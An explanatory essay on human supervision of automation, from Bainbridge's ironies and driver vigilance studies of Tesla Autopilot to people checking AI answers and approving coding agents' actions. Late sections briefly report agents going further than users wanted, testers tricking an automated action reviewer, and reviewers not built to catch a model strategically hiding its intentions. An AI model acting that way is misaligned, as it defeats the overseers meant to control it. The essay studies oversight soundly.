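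In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem that would remain even if supervisors always paid attention. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to people. Operators had to watch the automatic controls and take over when something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that leaving operators to monitor an automated process erodes the skills they need to take it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so experts who have spent years watching the controls may perform like novices when they have to take over after an alarm. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. And operators usually have to take over when the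 process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual.

An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date feel for the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds has no time for this. For failures that develop that quickly, she advised making the response automatic, whatever it cost. If that wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built.

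Better automation can leave a supervisor less prepared, because an operator who has to step in once a year gets almost no practice compared with one who steps in every hour. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Sellers of consumer products tend to do the opposite, since a car that drives well is easier to market as needing no training.

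Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than a person, the person can't verify in real time that each decision is right. At best, the person can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Forty years later, Mica Endsley argued in the journal Ergonomics (2023) that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI, and that AI's focus on cognitive tasks has created new challenges for the people who use it. Some of Bainbridge's remedies, such as giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on a simulator, would be hard to apply outside a workplace. Car owners, for example, have no employer to schedule these sessions.

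### Is sustained monitoring really impossible?

Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If this were literally true, no one could follow a warning to monitor a system on a long trip, and the legal argument about such warnings would be much simpler.

Mackworth found a decline of about 10 percent in the first half hour, not an end to effective attention. In the 1960s, Adams and colleagues found little or no decline, even over several hours, when people watched complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear. In 1981, Fisk and Schneider found no decline when people had practiced a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

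These exceptions have limits. People in Adams's experiments performed steadily but still missed many signals. Jerison, another vigilance researcher, found that watching three displays at once made the decline worse, and that the decline began with the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only up to a fairly low level, beyond which the decline returned. The failures of a driving system are too varied and too rare for most owners to practice catching them hundreds of times.

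Broadbent, an attention theorist, concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view until someone notices them. The vigilance decrement is therefore a problem for monitoring much more than for checking, and it gives little reason to excuse a user who never looks at a chatbot's answer.

Some psychologists also question how much laboratory tasks reveal about real work. To measure sensitivity accurately, researchers need plenty of false alarms, so they design tasks that produce them. Jerison objected that people keeping watch in real jobs rarely raise false alarms, and that designing tasks to produce more might remove the features that make vigilance difficult. However, *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists reports of the decline outside the laboratory, in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security camera monitoring and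 baggage screening. US soldiers became slower to detect targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty, and the researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

Adding a second watcher does not reliably solve the problem either. Uber returned to two operators per car after the Tempe crash, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* found mixed evidence for teams. Some did better than a single watcher, some did no better, and one did worse. In one experiment, a companion improved performance only when the companion could see how well the watcher was doing.

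People can often catch most clear signals for an hour or longer, so "impossible" is too strong a claim about everyone who watches anything for more than half an hour. But the evidence gives no reason to expect them to catch nearly all of a system's rare, brief and subtle failures when they have little to do and get no feedback. Telling them to try harder is a poor remedy. Breaks, feedback, stronger signals and alarms work better. Apart from breaks, most of these are things only the seller can build into the product.

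## What happens when drivers are told to supervise

Drivers of Level 2 cars have to do much the same kind of watching as the people in Mackworth's Clock Test. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether they also get worse at it over time. They put 22 young adults in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes. The participants watched for cars stopped at intersections and pressed a button when one was in a dangerous position, a hazard that the automation couldn't detect. They detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the start, according to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and rated the watching as difficult and stressful.

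The same researchers then gave 60 licensed drivers a nearly identical task to test whether people miss more hazards when watching is more demanding. Depending on their group, participants passed a stopped car every two or every four seconds, and the cars either alternated between the left and right sides of the road or appeared on a random side. About one car in 19 was dangerous. Drivers detected fewer hazards when cars came more often or the side was unpredictable. Detections fell by 6 to 20 percent over the drive, depending on the group, and the only significant drop between periods came after the first ten minutes. Rice University, where DeLucia worked, gives the range as 7 to 21 percent and reports that drivers detected at best about 88 percent of hazards even in those first ten minutes.

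The researchers had taken away these drivers' phones and watches, so they had nothing else to do. People can therefore lose track of the road without breaking any rule. The drivers became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to press the button, though the researchers suspect that some of the reluctance came from a practice drive with more frequent hazards.

The percentages probably don't apply to real highways. In the follow-up, each stopped car appeared out of fog and stayed visible for about a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out only 15 inches into the lane. A stalled truck on a clear day is much easier to see. But the simulator produced 48 to 96 hazards an hour, far more than a real driver encounters.

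Neither experiment included people driving manually, so the drive itself could have tired the participants. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) describes a further experiment by Greenlee's group that did include manual drivers. Their performance held steady over time, while people in the automated car became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. This suggests that supervising, rather than the length of the drive, caused the decline.

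### Almost no late responses on real roads

Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT seem to have found the opposite among Tesla owners and volunteers on ordinary roads. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they examined 18,928 disengagements, the moments when Autopilot stops driving and the human takes over. Annotators found 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash, and judged that the driver had anticipated each one or responded in time. The researchers called this "functional vigilance", which covers both noticing what matters and choosing sensibly when to let the system drive.

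Drivers covered 323,384 miles, about a third of them on Autopilot. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, they acted before a problem developed in 90.6 percent of the tricky situations and responded quickly to one in another 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other".

The researchers' choice of cases helps explain the perfect score. They started from disengagements, so in most cases the driver had already acted. A driver who was reading a message and never noticed the car drifting too close to a barrier would have left Autopilot on and would not have been in the sample.

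The data also contained no crashes, but the drivers covered only about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. Figures that Osmonbekov cites for Tesla's robotaxis imply that American drivers average roughly one crash every 456,000 miles. At that rate, we would expect about 0.25 crashes in the Autopilot miles. The study is decent evidence that these drivers handled everyday trouble well, but it was much too small to show how often supervision fails in the rare situations that kill people.

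If Fridman and colleagues annotated every disengagement, drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. The researchers suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have taught drivers where it was likely to fail. If so, drivers will probably supervise it less well as the software improves, which signal detection theory also predicts.

Edward Niedermeyer raised other objections in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. The short-term participants had passed criminal and driving record checks and had received more training than a normal buyer. The long-term participants drove their own Teslas and had volunteered through flyers, social networks and owners' forums, so many may have wanted the company to look good. Niedermeyer admits he may be biased because Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but the recruitment methods are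 still a weakness. He also quotes Elon Musk, who promoted the study, as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent.

### Where drivers look

A later MIT study, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, measured where drivers looked in 290 cases where they turned Autopilot off themselves on a highway, with no emergency. With Autopilot on, 22 percent of glances down or at the central touchscreen lasted more than two seconds. The figure was 4 percent with Autopilot off, according to ScienceAlert. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 205 feet in two seconds. Drivers did not make up for these glances by looking at the road for longer in between.

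*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar shift in total viewing time. Drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time when driving manually and 64 percent with Autopilot on.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain all of this. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways. Glances down and at the touchscreen increased immediately after the owners engaged Autopilot, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A vigilance decrement takes time to develop, but these drivers seem to have decided as soon as the car took over that it was safe to look elsewhere, which is closer to complacency.

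Telling people to pay attention doesn't always stop them from looking elsewhere. Jalal Eddine and colleagues told 27 volunteers in a simulator to keep their hands on the wheel, stay attentive and take over when necessary. During the automated drive, they were still more likely to look at roadside billboards than when they drove manually, and more likely to recognize them in a surprise test afterwards. Everyone received the instruction, so the experiment can't show whether they would have looked at more billboards without it.

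None of these glance studies links looking away to crashes. A driver who checks the touchscreen on an empty, straight road may have correctly judged that nothing is about to happen. Drivers could therefore look away more often and still almost always look back in time, and both sets of MIT findings would be right. The cases where drivers looked back too late would appear in crash records.

### The regulator's review of 956 crashes

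The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators describe reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They excluded 489, mostly because they lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot turned out to be off. That left 467:

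- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people.
- In 145, the car lost traction, often on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident, and the car left the road.

NHTSA's longer report, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), shows how long drivers could have seen the danger before impact in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators had good enough data to measure this.

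| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. The investigators could examine the driver's response in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 percent, the driver steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

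A lawyer for Tesla could use these numbers to blame the drivers. Tesla told them to watch the road, the hazard was in plain view, and most of them did nothing until it was too late. NHTSA agrees that attentive drivers could have avoided these crashes or made them less severe.

But NHTSA used the same numbers to criticize the design. The drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged but still crashed into things they could have seen. This pattern appeared in every version of Tesla's hardware. A check that passes drivers who aren't watching is defective as a safety measure if the seller can foresee that some drivers won't watch. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with a permissive system for driving, and that this made Tesla an outlier in the industry.

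These two conclusions are compatible. The conclusion that an attentive driver would have avoided this crash doesn't show how often people watch after a seller tells them to, or whether a different design would have made them watch more. The visibility figures alone aren't enough to determine who should have prevented the crash.

Crash records also can't show how often drivers fail. A driver who brakes in time usually avoids the crash and is never recorded, so late braking is bound to be common among recorded crashes. If drivers had faced 2,110 dangerous situations and handled 90 percent of them, there would have been 211 crashes. There would also have been 211 if they had faced 211,000 and handled 99.9 percent. The records would look much the same, though the drivers in the second case would be far better supervisors.

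To tell these possibilities apart, NHTSA would need to know how many miles people drove on Autopilot, on what kinds of road, and how often drivers prevented a crash. It would also need a comparable figure for manual drivers, who hit plainly visible objects too. The crash count was also incomplete, because Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. Many other carmakers learn of crashes through customers' claims and other means, so NHTSA didn't use raw counts to compare them with Tesla.

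There is strong evidence that some drivers stop watching and that some of them die or kill others, but it doesn't establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. In a June letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Markey cited a Reuters investigation to argue that Tesla's safety statistics for FSD are weak and misleading and expose gaps in NHTSA's own data. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add that redactions in the federal records make it hard for the public to learn what happened.

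Drivers could also turn off Autopilot's steering by accident. Most other systems that NHTSA tested let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed steering. Autopilot resisted the driver's input, and if the driver pushed harder, it switched off automatic steering but left cruise control on. In 43 of the 55 crashes involving accidental overrides that NHTSA examined in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Some of these drivers may have thought the car was still steering. A design that makes small corrections awkward can discourage drivers from staying as involved as they are told to be.

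### How cars monitor their drivers

Driver monitoring is meant to make people follow the warning to supervise. Some cars detect force or a hand's touch on the steering wheel. Others use cameras to track the driver's eyes or head. If the driver appears disengaged, the car gives a reminder, usually a message at first and then sounds or vibrations. Some cars eventually slow down and start a lockout, which prevents the driver from turning the system back on for a while.

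Every monitoring system measures a substitute for attention. Wheel sensors don't detect where a driver is looking, and cameras can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road is thinking about something else. The drivers in NHTSA's crash file could therefore pass Tesla's checks without being ready to brake.

Drivers also learn how the checks work. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a joint project of MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. They lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each participant had 90 minutes of training and kept the car for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked only for force on the steering wheel, although the cars also had cameras facing the driver. If the driver didn't respond to a flashing message, the car added one tone,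 then two. If the driver still didn't respond, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the drive.

The researchers recorded 3,858 reminders on 1,233 trips. Over the month, drivers responded to reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated and lockouts became rarer. But drivers also spent more time on other activities, looked away from the road more, and set off more first-stage reminders. They had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated.

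This fits earlier survey work cited by Mueller and colleagues, in which regular users called reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. A quick nudge of the wheel stops the alerts before they lead to a lockout, and the driver can then return to the phone. The monitoring did change behavior, but partly by teaching drivers how to stop the alerts.

Mueller and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that people who can learn a system's limits could also learn safer habits from stricter safeguards. That is plausible, especially if a camera checks that drivers are watching the road and repeated first-stage reminders lead to a lockout. But the study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much drivers would have looked away without reminders.

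The study also measured behavior rather than crashes, so it can't establish that driver monitoring prevents crashes. Mueller and colleagues point out that automatic emergency braking and lane departure warnings prevent certain types of crashes, but they classify partial automation as a convenience feature whose net safety benefit researchers still need to assess. On present evidence, good monitoring is probably better than a warning alone, since it responds when the driver looks away and can impose a consequence. But a seller can also loosen the monitoring. According to EVMagz, Musk said the latest FSD update allowed texting in some driving situations.

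### The recall and what came after

In December 2023, while the Autopilot investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was supposed to make warnings more effective, strengthen the controls that keep drivers engaged, and reduce confusion about which functions were on.

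NHTSA doubted that the recall remedy was enough. In April 2024, on the same day it closed the main investigation, it opened another, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), to evaluate the remedy. It had already identified 20 crashes involving cars with the new software and had concerns from its own preliminary tests. Without a mileage figure, the 20 crashes can't show that the remedy failed, since even a good remedy would leave some crashes.

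A more telling problem is that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need a stricter check are probably the least likely to choose it, and a safeguard that drivers can switch off is close to being another warning. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had left other updates that seemed to address the same problems out of the recall. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

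Two other investigations concern FSD. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. It upgraded the case in March 2026, and by then the case covered nine incidents, according to Electrek. The upgraded investigation covers 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA must complete it before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

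The other investigation, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), bears more directly on whether people can supervise. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most of the reports described cars running red lights or entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. At least some cars seem to have stopped fully at a red light and then driven into the intersection. NHTSA is asking whether drivers had any warning of what the car was about to do and enough time to respond or supervise safely.

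In these incidents, the hazard was often what the car itself did next, whereas in the Autopilot crashes it was usually something outside the car that a watchful driver could see coming. A driver supervising FSD can see a red light ahead but, unlike the driver of an ordinary car, has to guess whether the car will brake, and the software may give no sign until it starts braking.

At 45 miles per hour, a driver who waits for the software to begin a comfortable stop may have only about 1.7 seconds to recognize that it hasn't, decide to intervene and get a foot onto the brake. This rough estimate assumes that a comfortable stop slows the car at 10 feet per second squared, which takes about 218 feet. Braking twice as hard takes about 109 feet, and the car covers the difference in about 1.7 seconds. Braking earlier leaves more time, but a driver who always brakes before the software can act is hardly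 using it.

These figures are only an illustration, and some incidents may have left drivers much longer to respond. NHTSA hasn't decided whether drivers had enough time, and most of the initial reports were complaints rather than established findings. By December 2025 the number of reports had risen to about 80, of which 62 were complaints from drivers, according to EVMagz. NHTSA then extended some of Tesla's deadlines to February 2026, after the company said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). In late November 2026, Osmonbekov still described warning and response time as a question the investigation would examine.

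If NHTSA finds that drivers often had too little time to intervene, better driver monitoring won't fix the problem. Even a driver whom the camera shows to be looking at a red light could fail to stop the car in time. Tesla would have to make the software stop at red lights, have it show drivers what the car is about to do early enough for them to intervene, or stop offering it on roads where it can't do either.

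## How well people check AI answers and approve agents' actions

The vigilance decrement should be only a small problem when people check AI answers, because an answer stays in view until they act on it. But people still want more evidence before acting on a suspicion when failures are rare, and they still look less closely at a system that has usually worked.

Someone checking an AI answer has to produce the evidence, for example by finding a source or running code on an unusual input, whereas a driver can see it through the windshield. A chatbot's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones, so the text may give the reader no reason to check. For someone who only rereads an answer with a silent error, d′ (how different failures look from normal operation) may be close to zero. Extra time helps only if the reader spends it looking for something specific.

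### Programmers with time to look

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In another two, it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent error, meaning the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on unusual input.

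Participants had to pass the checks before submitting each task. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and that passing didn't guarantee correct code. So everyone had received an accurate warning that was more specific than the one chatbot users get.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference in search time was probably smaller.

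In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed errors, they had done something beyond the required checks. But in 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

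In 35 cases, about half, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error. They misread the evidence in five of those cases, and in four others they recognized the error but failed to fix it. The most common failure was not thinking of the right thing to test.

Programming skill seems to help people fix silent errors. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

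Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because only six people were in the group with the correct task in between.

Another reason for doubt is that participants fixed about 39 percent of the silent errors that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people alert and the effect then wore off, detection should have returned to about 39 percent, but it dropped to 9 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though chance probably exaggerated it.

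The overall 39 percent also depends on the tasks. Participants fixed 8 percent of silent errors in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. Two thirds of the tasks contained an error, which should have made people more suspicious than they would be of a good commercial agent. But missing an error had no consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort.

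### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

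In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and on average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least 20 percent must have edited the draft but left the error in. Like the programmers who reran the example, these doctors worked on the output without testing the part that was wrong. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked its medical content.

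Biro and colleagues suggested that a vigilance decrement might have contributed, because most drafts were fine. Complacency seems a better explanation, since the errors stayed on the screen and the doctors had only 18 messages to read. The simulation also can't show that the drafts made care worse, because all the doctors worked from them. Nobody knows how many would have missed the signs of a blood clot when writing a reply from scratch.

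### Learning when to distrust an assistant

A user who learned which answers to doubt could check fewer of them and still catch most errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer. Before the last conversation, that answer was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

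Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well to the chatbot's reliability. The chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the one that had always been wrong. Participants who didn't get this feedback apparently learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability, even from four conversations in which it was wrong every time. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent, which was not a significant difference.

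The questions were so hard that students in a preliminary test, choosing between two options, got 47 percent right, about what they would get by guessing. Participants also weren't allowed to look anything up, so the result applies to people who can't check an answer, not to people who could but don't bother. Ordinary chatbots also don't deliberately argue for wrong answers. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and if they never find out that an answer was wrong, they are in much the same position as the participants.

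In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams and introduced errors into 10, 30 or 50 percent of its output. The more errors people saw, the less they used the AI. Users may therefore become appropriately wary of an AI where its errors are visible but continue to trust it on questions where they are not.

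Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about 75 percent said they check its output at least some of the time, which could include someone who checks one answer in twenty. Even when people report their checking honestly, their answers are weak evidence of how many errors they catch, because the programmers who did extra checks in more than nine out of ten cases still missed most of the silent errors.

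### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts let people check an AI agent's requests instead of monitoring its work, which should make supervision easy, but an agent may ask hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

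If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a user who checks every one correctly will approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a line of code, and probably more likely to contain something the user doesn't want.

Anthropic got better evidence by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. About 17 percent rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5 percent did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

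That decline probably occurred because the testers had become used to clicking "approve", or had concluded from dozens of harmless commands that the next would be harmless too. It resembles a vigilance decrement, but the testers can't have missed a prompt by looking away, because each one waited for an answer. They had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers might protect their own files better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automated reviewer.

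Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information. The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what would happen.

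Even developers who review an agent's code carefully often approve some of its actions without checking them closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. These developers may assume that reviewing the finished code protects them, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

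Seventy percent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so the gap doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the risks would fix approval fatigue.

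Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it fits the programming experiment's evidence that people check better when they have something specific to look at.

### What developers of agents changed

Users found ways to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among users of OpenAI's Codex and lists unrestricted access, overly broad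 rules and approval without understanding as risks of asking for approval too often.

One response is a sandbox, an enclosed environment where an agent can act freely but can't reach the user's other files or the network. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent. A sandbox is a guard in the safety engineers' order, and it works even if the user approves everything. But someone has to configure it correctly, and many useful tasks require access to something outside it.

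Both companies have also handed most approvals to another AI. In OpenAI's system, a separate agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. In an example based on the company's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 need review. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 actions.

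Anthropic's auto mode, a similar system, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that it allowed. Also requiring these testers' approval would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

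Automated reviewers fail too. Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17 percent of them. The company wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and it still recommends such review for major changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to trick OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer isn't designed to catch a model strategically hiding its intentions.

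Filtering could also make the remaining prompts more effective. Signal detection theory predicts that people will act on weaker evidence when a larger share of cases are bad. If a reviewer removes 99 percent of the harmless requests, a prompt becomes a sign that something may be wrong, as the malware warnings were for browser users. Neither company's figures measure whether developers then read the prompts more carefully.

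### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI doesn't just tire people but wears down the abilities they need to supervise it, or, in the paper's words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people such as developers, who may lose the ability to judge code once they no longer write it.

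The argument has three steps, each with weaker evidence than the last. The first, which is well supported, is that agents produce more than people can properly review, so people rely on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code works because it passed a test. The programmers who missed silent errors took such shortcuts, and 69 percent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents.

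The second step is the claim that these habits cause a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of fading skills and weaker critical thinking among users of AI and other automation, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who use AI to write essays. These findings make the claim plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Writing an essay with AI is a different task from supervising an agent, and people who feel less sharp may still catch as many errors. A direct test would follow people who supervise agents for months and compare the share of errors they catch at the beginning and the end.

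In the programming experiment, however, people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing silent errors. Participants also improved with practice, fixing 28 percent of silent errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them which of their solutions had failed. They made additional checks about as often as before, but chose better ones and understood the results better. Wu and colleagues also cite records of Claude Code use in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Those users may have moved their attention to where it was more useful.

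The third step is what Mitchell and colleagues call a "potential" feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of what they do. Tired users approve output that is confident and easy to skim, so training could favor such output and make supervision still harder. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) supports parts of this loop. It found that repeated approvals by software practitioners may reflect fatigue, habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, so a company that reads them as satisfaction could be training on misleading data. But it is still conjecture that the loop has made any particular agent harder to supervise. Companies' growing use of AI feedback in training could also weaken the loop by making users' approvals matter less.

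Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorize as it works. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests a stronger reply, that people adapt only if they find out when the AI was wrong. People often don't find out about silent errors.

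Several of the paper's remedies would help people check AI work. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's work and tell reviewers when they miss one, or have people regularly do the task without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. Many of their remedies also need an organization to run them. Someone using a chatbot at home, for example, has no colleague to take over when they get tired.

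### When a check is worth its cost

Even a user who never tires shouldn't check everything. Regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. That can be sensible. A check pays for itself, on average, only if

p × f × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, f is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss the error would cause, and c is the cost of checking.

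Suppose that 2 percent of answers are wrong and that a check finds 40 percent of the errors, close to the 39 percent in the programming experiment. Suppose also that a check takes five minutes of someone who earns $36 an hour, so it costs $3. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.40 × $100 = $0.80 if an error would cost $100, and $80 if an error would cost $10,000. It is worth its cost when an error would cost more than $375.

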